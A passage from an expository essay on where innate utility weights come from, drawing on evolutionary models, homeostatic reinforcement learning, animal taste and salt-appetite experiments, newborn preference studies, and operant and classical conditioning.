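Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options that an animal can't tell apart in advance. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. Suppose the animal tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and chooses at random if they gave the same number.

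- A does better in the trial with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
- The two options tie with probability 4/9, and the animal then picks A half the time, which adds 2/9.
- The animal therefore commits to A with probability 2/3 and makes the wrong choice with probability 1/3.

An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 offspring on average, while the animal that experiments has 14/9 once it has committed. If the two types start out equally common and reproduce at these rates, the type with the inborn preference will be about four times as common after twenty generations. The inborn preference reflects the results of many ancestors' lives, which no individual could observe.

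Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, credit Robson with this argument and add another. Selection can easily adjust how much an animal likes something, but it can't easily build in knowledge of causes. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, the ones with the most useful degree of liking will leave more descendants, even if the reason it helps is complicated. Giving an animal inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder. The animal also couldn't work out these effects for itself quickly enough. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. A person would have to observe thousands of encounters to tell reliably whether some food raised that chance to 3%.

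In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option such as a meal. If it accepts, it goes on to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it rejects, with probability *q*. It doesn't know these probabilities and has only rough estimates. It gets a utility of 1 from reproducing and a utility of *y* from the meal itself, so it accepts when

*y* + (estimate of *p*) − (estimate of *q*) > 0.

Suppose eating would actually raise the animal's chances from 0.70 to 0.80, but it estimates them at 0.70 if it eats and 0.75 if it doesn't. If *y* is zero, it doesn't eat, because 0.70 − 0.75 is negative. If *y* is 0.1, the total is 0.05 and it eats. If a leopard is standing over the food and the animal's estimate for eating drops to 0.40, the total is −0.25 even with the extra 0.1, so it stays away. A moderate liking for food therefore corrects small errors of judgment without overriding good evidence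 of danger.

Samuelson and Swinkels show that, apart from a few special cases, utility for outcomes alone is best only if the animal processes its information flawlessly. Otherwise, the animal does better if it also values some of the steps that lead to those outcomes. The ideal weight on a step isn't equal to the step's full value for reproduction, because the weight only has to make up for what the animal fails to understand. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. The errors that matter most are those the animal makes when it is nearly undecided, because a small change in how much it likes a step can't affect its other choices.

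The best weight can also depend on the animal's immediate surroundings. Suppose that hunting conditions change quickly, so the animal's own impressions of them are worth trusting, but famine can return even after many good years. The animal should then take its doubts about a dangerous hunt seriously, but mostly ignore its impression that it can afford to skip a meal. One fixed liking for meat can't produce both responses well. If the animal also feels worse when it doesn't eat meat that is within reach, it will rarely pass up an available meal but can still decide against the hunt. This may be why people find cashews harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. Even an inborn utility function might therefore assign a meal different values in different settings.

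Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion for an animal that reasons correctly but lacks information about which conditions have lasted over evolutionary time. The simplest utility function that works in their model is the number of offspring plus an extra term for actions such as eating. An individual with this function will sometimes give up expected offspring for more food. They see support for this in modern history, since people in many countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, but that trend also fits many other theories. The better evidence for an inborn weight on physical well-being comes from what animals do when they are hungry or thirsty.

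### Drive as distance from a set point

The models so far treat the value of food as if it were much the same from hour to hour, but a meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by combining reinforcement learning with homeostasis, the keeping of bodily variables near set points. Each variable *i*, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current level *h*ᵢ and a set point *h*ᵢ*. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its whole bodily state H is from the set points:

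D(H) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

The numbers *n* and *m* control how strongly large gaps count. If an outcome such as a meal changes the bodily state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

With a single variable and *n* = *m* = 1, drive is the gap between the level and the set point. If the set point is 10 and the animal is at 6, its drive is 4. A meal that brings it to 8 reduces the drive to 2, for a reward of 2. A meal that brings it to 10 gives a reward of 4. A meal that takes it to 13 leaves it 3 units above the set point, so the reward is only 1. A meal that takes it to 15 raises the drive to 5, so the reward is −1 and overeating is a punishment.

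Keramati and Gutkin get more realistic results when *n* is larger than *m* and both are larger than 1. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the gap. The meal that takes the animal from 6 to 8 is now worth 16 − 4 = 12, while an equal meal that takes it from 8 to 10 is worth only 4. This agrees with experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food. The animal also avoids risk. At 6, a guaranteed gain of 2 is worth 12, but an even chance of gaining 4 or nothing is worth only 8 on average. One need also reduces the value of meeting another. The meal that takes the animal from 8 to 10 is worth 4 if it has no other need, but only about 0.5 if it is also 4 units short of water.

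Staying at the set point brings no reward in this model, because only a change can reduce the drive. Even so, an animal gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy recovering. With the simple version of drive, falling from 10 to 6 gives a reward of −4 and returning to 10 gives +4, for a total of zero. If the animal values a reward one step later at only 90% of an immediate one, the recovery is worth 3.6 and the total is −0.4. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, for an animal that discounts the future, the behavior that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. If the animal didn't discount, only its starting and final states would matter, and a nearly fatal route would be worth as much as a safe one.

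They also simulate an animal that starts with no idea which actions are good, because every action has a learned value of zero. It has one bodily variable, which begins 30 units from the set point and which each action raises or lowers by one unit. At first the animal moves at random, so a long run in one direction is unlikely, and ten steps the same way have a probability of less than one in a thousand. Whenever it retraces its steps, it has already learned which direction hurt. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each taking 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61. The simulation doesn't specify what deviation would be fatal, so it doesn't show whether learning this way is safe. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection makes people especially fearful of dangers they can't safely learn about by experience, and an animal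 with such fears would not have to explore so freely.

This simulated animal shows one way to solve the bootstrapping problem. Its set point makes some changes rewarding before it has learned to prefer any action. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points as products of evolution, so the animal doesn't choose them. The model also resolves what Juechems and Summerfield called the reward paradox, because the animal's body determines which experiences count as rewards.

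Digestion takes time, however, and the animal has to learn from a meal before the meal has changed its body. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that it estimates the effect of food from taste and smell, and that the reward depends on this estimate rather than on the food's actual effect. Because the estimate can be wrong, experiments can test whether an animal's weight on physical well-being is a weight on the actual state of its body or on the estimate.

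### Signals, bodily condition and the thought of being well

The claim that physical well-being starts with a positive weight could mean three things.

- **A weight on bodily signals.** The animal wants sweet tastes and warm skin, and wants pain to stop, whatever causes these sensations.
- **A weight on actual bodily condition.** The animal wants enough sugar in its blood and no damage to its tissues, and it will act to bring this about even if the usual sensations are missing.
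- **A weight on the proposition "I am physically well".** The agent wants this to be true. A person with such a desire might refuse a drug that made her feel wonderful while an illness killed her.

In ordinary life, sweet food usually nourishes, and someone who feels well usually has some reason to think she is well. Experimenters can separate sweetness from nourishment with saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories.

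Hungry rats will run a maze or press a bar for saccharin, which has no calories. Sheffield and Roby (1950) argued that the sweet taste is itself a reward. If rats worked for saccharin only because they had learned to associate sweetness with food, they should have stopped as they kept tasting it without getting any calories, but they did not. Valenstein (1967) later gave rats a choice between a 0.25% saccharin solution and a 3% glucose solution. Well-fed rats preferred the glucose, but during 30 days on restricted food, when they most needed the calories, they preferred the saccharin. Valenstein noted that this doesn't always happen, but that a rat with this preference could starve unnecessarily.

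These results support a weight on bodily signals. If the rats had cared only about their actual condition, the hungry ones should have taken the glucose. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the sweet taste makes the rat overestimate how much the drink will reduce its hunger. A rat at 6 might expect to reach 8, get a reward of 2, and still be at 6. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of need. An animal already at its set point of 10 would lose 1 by eating another unit of plain food, but with a bonus of 1.5 it gains 0.5 and keeps eating. Saccharin might work through a mistaken estimate or through a pleasure independent of hunger, and either would amount to a weight on taste.

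A second kind of experiment removes the taste but keeps the calories. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues studied mice that lack a gene needed for tasting sweetness. After repeated sessions in which the mice could learn the effects of drinking sugar water, both these mice and normal ones drank significantly more of it, according to Scientific American. When given sucralose, another calorie-free sweetener, the normal mice still drank more of it than of plain water, but the mice that couldn't taste sweetness did not. Sugar also triggered the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, in the brains of the mice that couldn't taste it.

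So an animal can come to like a drink for what it does after being swallowed, which shows that taste isn't the only thing that counts. But the mice may have been responding to sensors elsewhere in the body rather than to their actual bodily condition. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an experiment on mice that couldn't taste sweetness. The mice got sugar on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two comparison groups later chose the sugar side 70% and 79% of the time. A group without a certain type of nerve cell in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that monitors the body, chose it 50% of the time, as expected by chance. The difference from one of the comparison groups was not statistically significant. The mice without these cells presumably still digested the sugar and got its calories, but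 they seem to have lost the signal that the calories had arrived.

The review *Dietary sugars* reports that the same kind of taste-blind mice learned to prefer glucose but not fructose when they had 24 hours to choose. Both sugars supply calories, so mice responding to calories alone should have learned to prefer both.

How food or water enters the body also matters. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then replaced the green key with a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for others. The animals that got water by mouth soon started pecking the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst eased. The others never started, although each peck would have relieved their thirst. But when animals got part of their water by mouth and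 part by tube, when they stopped depended on the total amount. Taste and swallowing seem to have motivated the animals to work for water, while the state of their bodies determined when they stopped.

Food can be rewarding when it is delivered directly to the stomach. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman, who let hungry rats drink a flavored saccharin solution for five minutes and then put liquid food directly into their stomachs. The rats learned to prefer the flavor that came before the food, which counts against the strict view that food must be tasted to be rewarding. But improving the body's supply of energy may not always be rewarding. When Jacques Le Magnen injected glucose into the abdominal cavity, outside the gut, his rats learned to avoid the flavor that came with it. We would expect this result if the gut has to detect sugar for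 it to be rewarding, though the injection may have been unpleasant for other reasons.

A bodily state has to affect the brain before it can affect a choice, so it is hard to see how a weight on actual condition could work without signals. Even internal states can be hard to detect. Spurrett's example is temperature, which the brain has to estimate from scattered receptors. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. Selection can at most favor signals that usually track the body's condition. An observer could then say that the animal's behavior serves its health, as Keramati and Gutkin proved for an animal with accurate estimates. That explains why the weights exist, but the animal still acts on the signals.

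These signals include more than hunger and thirst. Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth one even when only the wire one supplied milk. If they had valued only food, they should have preferred the wire mother. Soft contact seems to have a weight of its own, perhaps because a wild infant must hold on to its mother to survive. The result again supports a weight on signals, since cloth can feel like a mother without protecting the infant. A list of homeostatic variables such as blood sugar and temperature may therefore leave out some of the first things an infant wants.

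A signal also needs more than a sensation to have weight. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, feel pain but don't mind it, even though they can recognize the sensation and their bodies are as vulnerable as anyone else's. This suggests that the weight belongs to the affective reaction rather than to the bare sensation or the injury. The condition shows that a person can feel pain without wanting it to stop, but it can't show what a newborn starts with, because it appears in people who have lost a normal reaction.

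Knowing that something is bad for you may not be enough either. Robson describes an experiment in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses, for a net gain. The other two gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, for a net loss. Healthy people began to favor the good decks before they could explain why, and by then their skin showed a reaction to the bad ones. People with damage to one part of the frontal lobes had no such reaction and kept drawing from the bad decks, even after they understood why those decks were worse. The comparison with health is indirect, since the losses were in a card game, but the result makes it less likely that the thought "I am physically well" could motivate anyone without some affect attached to it.

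None of the animal experiments supports an inborn weight on the proposition that one is physically well. A starving rat that prefers saccharin to glucose isn't acting on a desire to be healthy, and a mouse can learn to like sugar without any concept of health. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument also counts against such a weight, because an inborn concept of physical health would need much of the causal knowledge that selection can't easily supply. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people form new set points as they learn, and physical health is one of their examples. If they are right, the desire to be well develops later, as bodily signals become attached to a concept. That desire can then oppose the signals it came from. A child with diabetes can learn to want normal blood sugar and turn down a cake, although cake still tastes as good to her as before.

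## What newborns and untrained animals already like and dislike

The rats that drank saccharin were adults and had eaten many meals before anyone tested them. They might have been born liking sweetness or learned to like it from their mothers' milk. To find an animal's first weights, researchers have to rule out learning as their source.

One way to tell whether a preference is innate is to test the animal at birth, before its first meal. This rules out learning from food and from parents, but not learning in the womb. It also misses innate preferences that appear later, as teeth do. A second way is to control how the animal is raised, for example by hatching a chick in the dark and then showing it the first moving thing it has ever seen. This rules out only the experiences that the researchers withheld. A third way, which works even with adults, is to put an animal into a bodily state it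 has never been in and see whether it immediately values something differently. Even if the animal has met the thing many times, it can't have learned what the thing is worth in the new state.

### Faces that newborns make at tastes

Jacob Steiner noticed that adults of different ages and cultures made much the same faces at the same tastes. He suspected that these reactions were inborn, so he tested infants 3 to 10 hours after birth, before they had been fed. He reports that they made the same faces as the adults (Steiner, 1997, *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals*). Their faces relaxed and they sucked and smiled after a drop of sugar solution, squinted and pursed their lips after citric acid, and gaped after bitter quinine (Forestell and Mennella, 2017, *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance*).

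*Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983) describes a better-controlled experiment with 23 newborns. The people who scored the videotapes didn't know which taste each baby had received, so knowing that a baby had tasted sugar couldn't lead them to see a smile that wasn't there. Some facial movements occurred with every taste, but others went consistently with one taste, and stronger solutions produced these more often.

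Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster later recorded newborns' individual muscle movements, using the same concentrations of sugar, acid and quinine as Steiner. According to Forestell and Mennella, they confirmed the pursed lips, gaping and relaxed sucking, but saw no smiles, the reaction that had most resembled adult pleasure. The babies first reacted to sugar by briefly raising their cheeks or wrinkling their noses, which looks more like distaste. Even so, they reacted differently to the three tastes.

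On rare occasions, Steiner also tested infants born with severe malformations of the forebrain, including anencephalic infants, who lack the cerebrum. They reacted to tastes in the same way as other newborns. He concluded that the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, mainly controls these reactions. He presumably tested few such infants, but even a few cases show that an infant can gape at quinine without the parts of the brain that people use to think about what they taste.

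This result makes it less likely that the reactions are learned, but also less clear that they express feelings. Perhaps a newborn gapes at quinine by reflex, as a cockroach runs from a gust of air. Steiner stressed that no one can measure feelings directly, and suggested that it might be better to call tastes "acceptable" or "to be avoided" than pleasant or unpleasant. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who is more skeptical, notes in *Facial configurations in newborns* that infants may wrinkle their noses at a taste without feeling disgust. She cites work by Linda Camras and Oster, who found that babies' facial movements in two different emotional situations were indistinguishable.

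A utility weight has to affect what the infant does, though it needn't involve any feeling, so how much a newborn drinks is better evidence than its facial expression. Forestell and Mennella report that newborns drink more of a sugar solution than of water, and less of a weak sugar solution when it contains citric acid. These results support a positive weight on sweetness and a negative one on sourness.

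It is less clear whether newborns dislike bitterness, because their facial expressions don't always match how much they drink. They gape more at stronger solutions of urea, which is bitter, but they drank about as much weakly sweetened water with urea as without it. Infants begin to refuse urea at about two weeks. Perhaps they dislike the taste from the start but can't yet control their drinking well enough to avoid it. Or the gape may be a reflex at first, and the dislike may develop later.

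Newborns react to savory broth with glutamate much as they do to sugar. Infants prefer this broth to plain broth, but they reject glutamate in plain water. Newborns don't consistently like or dislike salt, but infants develop a preference for it by about six months.

Newborn animals react to tastes too, which suggests that mammals need little learning to respond to sweetness and bitterness. *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups* describes a test of 90 rats in which sweet drops mostly produced licking and rhythmic mouth movements, and quinine produced gaping and head movements. The sweet drops included saccharin, so the reaction doesn't require calories. Ganchrow, Oppenheimer and Steiner ran a similar test on 33 rabbits less than a day old, described in *Behavioural displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rabbit pups*.

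For smell, however, *Facial and Autonomic Responses to Biological and Artificial Olfactory Stimuli* (1997) gives no convincing evidence that newborns like and dislike odors as adults do. It reports tests of three-day-olds with odors such as vanillin, butyric acid and breast milk. Steiner, by contrast, thought that newborns also make inborn faces at food odors.

A newborn has already experienced some flavors, because flavors from its mother's food reach it in the womb. Ustun and colleagues (2022) gave pregnant women capsules of carrot or kale and used ultrasound to watch their fetuses' faces. The 35 fetuses exposed to carrot made laughter-like faces more often, and the 34 exposed to kale made crying-like faces more often. This could mean that likes and dislikes exist before birth. It also means that a fetus can detect flavors for weeks before birth, so a newborn's preference for a particular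 food might be learned. Learning seems a less plausible explanation for a general liking for sweetness.

Innate weights, such as the dislike of bitterness, can also change quickly. Some infants drink a formula whose milk proteins have been broken down, which makes it taste bitter, sour and savory. Forestell and Mennella describe a test in which infants aged four to nine months ate a bitter cereal. While eating it, 38% of the breastfed infants and 25% of those on ordinary cow's milk formula gaped. None of the infants on the bitter formula gaped, and they ate more of the cereal.

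### Salt when the body needs it

The best evidence that a preference can be innate in an adult comes from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats in a chamber with three metal levers. When the first lever came out of the wall, with a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A squirt of sugar solution followed the second lever, which was on the opposite wall, and nothing followed the third. The squirts came whether or not the rats pressed a lever.

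After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had almost certainly never been in this state, because laboratory animals' food contains plenty of sodium (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*).

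The next day the levers came out again, this time with no squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them licked their lips or paws near the end of its appearances, as rats do when something tastes good. Every time they had tasted the strong salt solution, it had been disgusting. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active or more interested in levers generally.

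Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the salt solution only after this test, and the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of liking it as on any earlier day. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

A learner that stores only the value of past rewards can't produce this result. Suppose it keeps a number V for the salt lever, and after each squirt it moves V part of the way toward the reward it has just received:

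new V = old V + 0.1 × (reward − old V).

If each squirt has a reward of −4 and V starts at zero, V is about −3.98 after 50 pairings. The injections don't change V, because the rat learns nothing about the lever while it is out of the chamber, so the rat should back away when the lever next appears. If the rat then counts the missing squirt as a reward of zero, V rises to about −3.58. Further appearances without squirts could bring V close to zero, but never above it. A need that simply magnified stored values would make the lever more repellent, since doubling −3.98 gives −7.96.

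Zhang and colleagues' model avoids this problem because a bodily need can add to the learned value instead of multiplying it. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the added amount is log κ, where κ stands for the current state of the brain and equals 1 in the state the rats were trained in. Since log 1 = 0, the salt lever keeps its learned value of −4 in that state. If the deficiency raises log κ to 7, the lever's value becomes 3 and the rat approaches. Adding the same 7 to the third lever, which had a learned value of zero, would make it more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats actually ignored it. The addition therefore has to be specific to salt, and the rat has to remember that the salt lever came before something salty.

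Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rat must have remembered the taste of the salt and evaluated it afresh, given what its body now needed. A stored value for the lever wouldn't have been enough, because it doesn't record whether the lever was bad because of salt or because of an electric shock. Remembering the taste wouldn't have been enough either if the rat valued it by recalling how much it had liked it before, because all its memories of that intense saltiness were unpleasant.

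In Keramati and Gutkin's model, where reward is the reduction in drive, the same squirt of salt water can be rewarding or punishing. If the set point for sodium is 10 and a squirt adds 4, the reward is −4 for a rat already at 10 but +4 for a rat at 4. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a drive function of this kind to model how sodium need changes an animal's response to salt. A rat that remembered only the −4 would still avoid the lever when it needed sodium. It has to remember that the lever leads to salt and value the salt according to its current sodium level.

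So the rats learned what the lever meant, but their liking for salt when they lacked it must have been innate. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes similar shifts with hunger, thirst and cold, so the value that the first utility function assigns to each taste probably depends on the state of the body.

The experiment used only twelve rats, although essentially all of them behaved the same way. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that learning to nibble the sugar lever may have prepared the rats to find another metal lever attractive. An innate value also doesn't automatically guide everything an animal does. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned which action produced salt often failed to perform it when they first became salt-deficient, until they had tasted salt in that state. Similarly, Bernard Balleine found that rats trained while hungry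 kept pressing a lever for food after they were full. The salt lever may have mattered because it was right in front of the rats and came just before the taste.

### Faces, movement and surprise

Some innate preferences don't seem to meet any immediate bodily need. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in the dark and then showed them animations of moving dots. The chicks preferred to approach dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen over dots that moved at random or as a rigid object. They had never seen a hen, so they couldn't have learned this from watching one. But they approached dots that moved like a walking cat just as readily. As with saccharin, the preference seems to be for a signal that usually goes with something useful, here a mother hen, rather than for the useful thing itself.

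Chicks also prefer patterns that look like faces. Human newborns seem to share this preference, though psychologists have argued about it for decades. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved simple drawings in front of 40 newborns, with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank outline. Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 and got the same basic result, then tried it again in a second hospital. They also found that the preference declined during the second month of life.

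Researchers have since disagreed about what the newborns prefer. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues argued that newborns like any pattern with more elements in its upper half, whether or not it looks like a face. This preference would be much simpler to inherit than one for faces. A face has two eyes above one mouth, so a baby with this preference would still look at faces most of the time. The explanation doesn't seem to work for chicks. In 2010 Orsola Rosa-Salva and colleagues found that chicks that had never seen a face preferred a face-like pattern to an equally top-heavy non-face pattern.

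The chicks provide stronger evidence of a utility weight than the babies do, because the chicks walked toward what they preferred. Newborns can do little but look, and people look at things they don't want, such as car accidents. The babies' behavior may show only that faces hold their attention.

Newborns who have got used to one pattern tend to look longer at a new one, but that may only show that they notice the difference, not that they are curious. There is better evidence of curiosity in older infants. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. The infants then explored that toy more than one that had behaved normally. They tended to bang the toy that had gone through the wall and drop the one that had floated, as if to check what it would do.

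Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, cites evidence that curiosity, novelty and surprise often motivate very young children even without any other reward, and counts this as an innate motive. That seems likely, but the case is weaker than for sweetness. By 11 months an infant has handled hundreds of objects, and adults have smiled at her for doing so. Infants also have to learn that solid things don't pass through walls before they can find it surprising. The innate part could be a weight on surprise in general. Such a weight would be unusual because, unlike a liking for sugar, it can't stay attached to a particular object such as a rattle once the object is no longer new.

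### Snakes and flowers

An animal can also inherit a tendency to learn some weights more easily than others. Monkeys raised in laboratories usually aren't afraid of snakes, but they can become afraid by watching a frightened monkey. In 1990 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka tested whether monkeys learn some fears more easily this way. They edited videotapes so that one group of rhesus monkeys saw another monkey react with fear to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers, while a second group saw the opposite. The first group became afraid of snakes, but the second group didn't become afraid of either flowers or snakes.

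Cook and Mineka checked whether the monkeys found the flowers harder to see or remember than the snakes by using the same images as signals in a task where monkeys worked for food. The monkeys learned about as quickly with the flowers as with the snakes. The difference appeared when they had to connect the image with fear.

These monkeys began with a weight near zero on snakes, and watching another monkey fear a snake easily made that weight negative. So they had an innate bias in how they learned new weights. They must also have had at least one innate weight, since watching a frightened monkey has to be unpleasant, or frightening in itself, before it can make a snake seem bad. The experiment compared only a few objects, so it doesn't show how detailed such biases are. But it fits Samuelson and Swinkels's suggestion about dangers that are unsafe to learn about by experience.

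### How many starting weights there are

Two weights are independent if one can change while the other stays the same. Salt and sugar therefore have separate weights, because the injections reversed the rats' response to one lever but not to the other. Harlow's monkeys wanted soft contact whether or not it came with milk. The mice that couldn't taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar, which suggests that calories in the gut have a separate weight from taste. Sourness, bitterness, water, warmth and pain probably have separate weights too, since an animal deals with each differently. With the chicks' preference for lifelike movement, this makes about ten weights, and novelty might be another.

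That number is rough because it combines results from rats, mice, monkeys, chicks and humans, and nobody has shown that any one species has all of these weights. Human newborns don't consistently like salt, for example, and their dislike of bitterness doesn't at first affect how much they drink. Bitter and sour tastes might also trigger a single tendency to reject food. Still, a single inborn desire, such as a general wish for pleasure or for health, would not explain why the rats' needs changed the value of one thing at a time.

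Most of these experiments also show only whether a weight is positive or negative. An infant choosing between warmth and milk has to weigh one against the other, and tests that present one taste or pattern at a time can't show how she does this.

Psychologists have proposed broader lists of innate human motives. Abraham Maslow's list, as Rigoli describes it, runs from physiological needs through safety, love and belonging, self-esteem, intellectual stimulation, and beauty and order, to self-actualization, the fulfillment of one's talents and interests. Maslow thought people pursue the higher motives only once they have satisfied the lower ones. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed a shorter list of competence, relatedness and autonomy. Rigoli thinks the evidence supports two kinds of innate motive beyond the basic physiological ones, curiosity and social motives. In every culture studied,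 very young children help others without being asked, and seek closeness and shared attention with adults.

Harlow's monkeys make it hard to doubt that some kind of social motive is innate. But young children have already spent a long time with people who feed and comfort them, so their helpfulness might be partly learned. The evidence from infants has not held up well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed six- and ten-month-old infants a puppet-like character trying to climb a hill, with one character helping it and another pushing it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2025, 37 laboratories published a repeat of the experiment, with 567 infants in the final sample. About 49% chose the helper, as expected by chance.

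The rest of Maslow's list goes well beyond the evidence from newborns and untrained animals. An infant can hardly want self-esteem before she has some idea of herself, or want to fulfill her talents before she knows what they are. These desires could still be innate and, like teeth, appear in every normal person at a certain age. But researchers can't easily test this, because children have had years to learn the desires by the time they appear, and researchers can't raise children without other people. Young infants often protest when someone holds their arms still. That might be an early desire for autonomy, or they might just find it uncomfortable.

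## How reward and punishment create new ends

Many adults badly want money, praise or good exam results, which no newborn wants. An agent that starts with about ten weights, on things like sweetness, warmth and pain, has to acquire its other weights. Two simple kinds of learning, shared by animals and people, might explain how. One is operant learning, and the other is classical conditioning, which changes how an animal reacts to something depending on what follows it.

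### Learning from consequences

Operant learning takes four steps.

1. An animal tries different actions, at first more or less at random.
2. One action has a result, such as a sweet taste, that sets off a reward signal in the animal's brain.
3. The signal strengthens the animal's tendency to do what it has just done. A punishment signal, such as pain, weakens it.
4. The animal performs the rewarded action more often, so it gets the reward more often, which strengthens the tendency further.

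Suppose a baby can suck with short pauses or long ones. Each tendency starts with a strength of 1, she chooses in proportion to the strengths, and each reward adds 1 to the strength of the tendency she has just acted on. At first she makes short pauses half the time. If only short pauses bring a reward, she makes them 2/3 of the time after one reward, 3/4 after two and 10/11 after nine. She never predicts a result or compares one with another, so she doesn't need a utility function to learn this way. But if nothing ever set off her reward signal, she would go on making short pauses half the time.

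Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer showed in 1980 that newborns can learn from consequences. Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother’s voice*, an article on a parenting website, says that they tested ten babies less than three days old, each sucking on a nipple wired to recording equipment. The length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether a baby heard her mother reading a Dr. Seuss story or another woman's voice. The babies changed their sucking to hear their mothers. *A Melodic Contour Repeatedly Experienced by Human Near-Term Fetuses* points out that this kind of procedure directly compares how rewarding two sounds are. A baby who sucked more in response to any interesting sound would show no preference.

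Newborns also seem to notice whether their sucking controls what they hear. Spence (1984), in *Newborns' Preference for Female Voices as a Function of Spectral Composition*, describes an experiment in which babies learned to suck in a particular pattern to hear a woman's voice. When the voice later came on regardless of what they did, they became upset. Other babies, who began with a voice they couldn't control, never became upset, and they didn't learn to control it when they later could.

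The babies in DeCasper and Fifer's experiment had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers since birth, according to Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*. They had probably learned to like their mothers' voices in the womb. Spence reports that newborns who had spent as much time with their fathers since birth didn't prefer their fathers' voices to other men's. She and DeCasper also asked pregnant women to read a story aloud twice a day during the last five weeks of pregnancy. The women read it 68 times on average, about five hours in total. Their newborns changed their sucking to hear that story instead of a new one, even when a stranger read both. Babies who had heard neither story before birth didn't change their sucking.

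DeCasper and Fifer's experiment is good evidence of operant learning but doesn't show operant learning creating a new end. The babies already wanted to hear their mothers, and they learned how to make that happen. It is less clear how they came to want it, since a fetus doesn't get food or relief from pain after hearing its mother speak. Spence's explanation is that newborns find familiar sounds rewarding. If she is right, an innate weight on familiarity could give a baby a weight on one particular voice, with no other reward involved.

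But recognizing a sound isn't enough to make a baby work for it. Moon and her colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings of the single word "baby". Earlier brain recordings had indicated that newborns can tell whether their mother or a stranger is saying it. Yet 36 newborns sucked about 29 times a minute when they could hear their mother and 27 times a minute when they could hear a stranger, a difference small enough to be chance. Perhaps a single repeated word lacks the changes in pitch and rhythm that make a mother's voice appealing.

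### Learning what a bell is worth

In classical conditioning, the animal doesn't have to do anything. A bell rings and food arrives. At first the dog salivates only at the food, but after several pairings it salivates at the bell. The standard mathematical description is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which gave the salt lever its stored value of −3.98 in the earlier example:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + a(R − V(t)).

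V(t) is the value of the bell before pairing t, R is the reward that follows, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is usually larger for more noticeable cues. The prediction error, R − V(t), measures how much better the result was than the dog expected from the bell.

Suppose the bell starts with a value of zero, food has a reward of 1, and a is 0.3. After one pairing, the bell's value is 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. After two, it is 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51. The next three pairings bring it to 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83. Each pairing removes 30% of the remaining error, so after n pairings the value is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

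The bell's value also depends on the size and likelihood of the reward. If the food is worth 2, the bell's value reaches 1.66 after five pairings. If the food is worth 1 and arrives only half the time, the bell's value eventually fluctuates around 0.5, although the dog has never calculated a probability.

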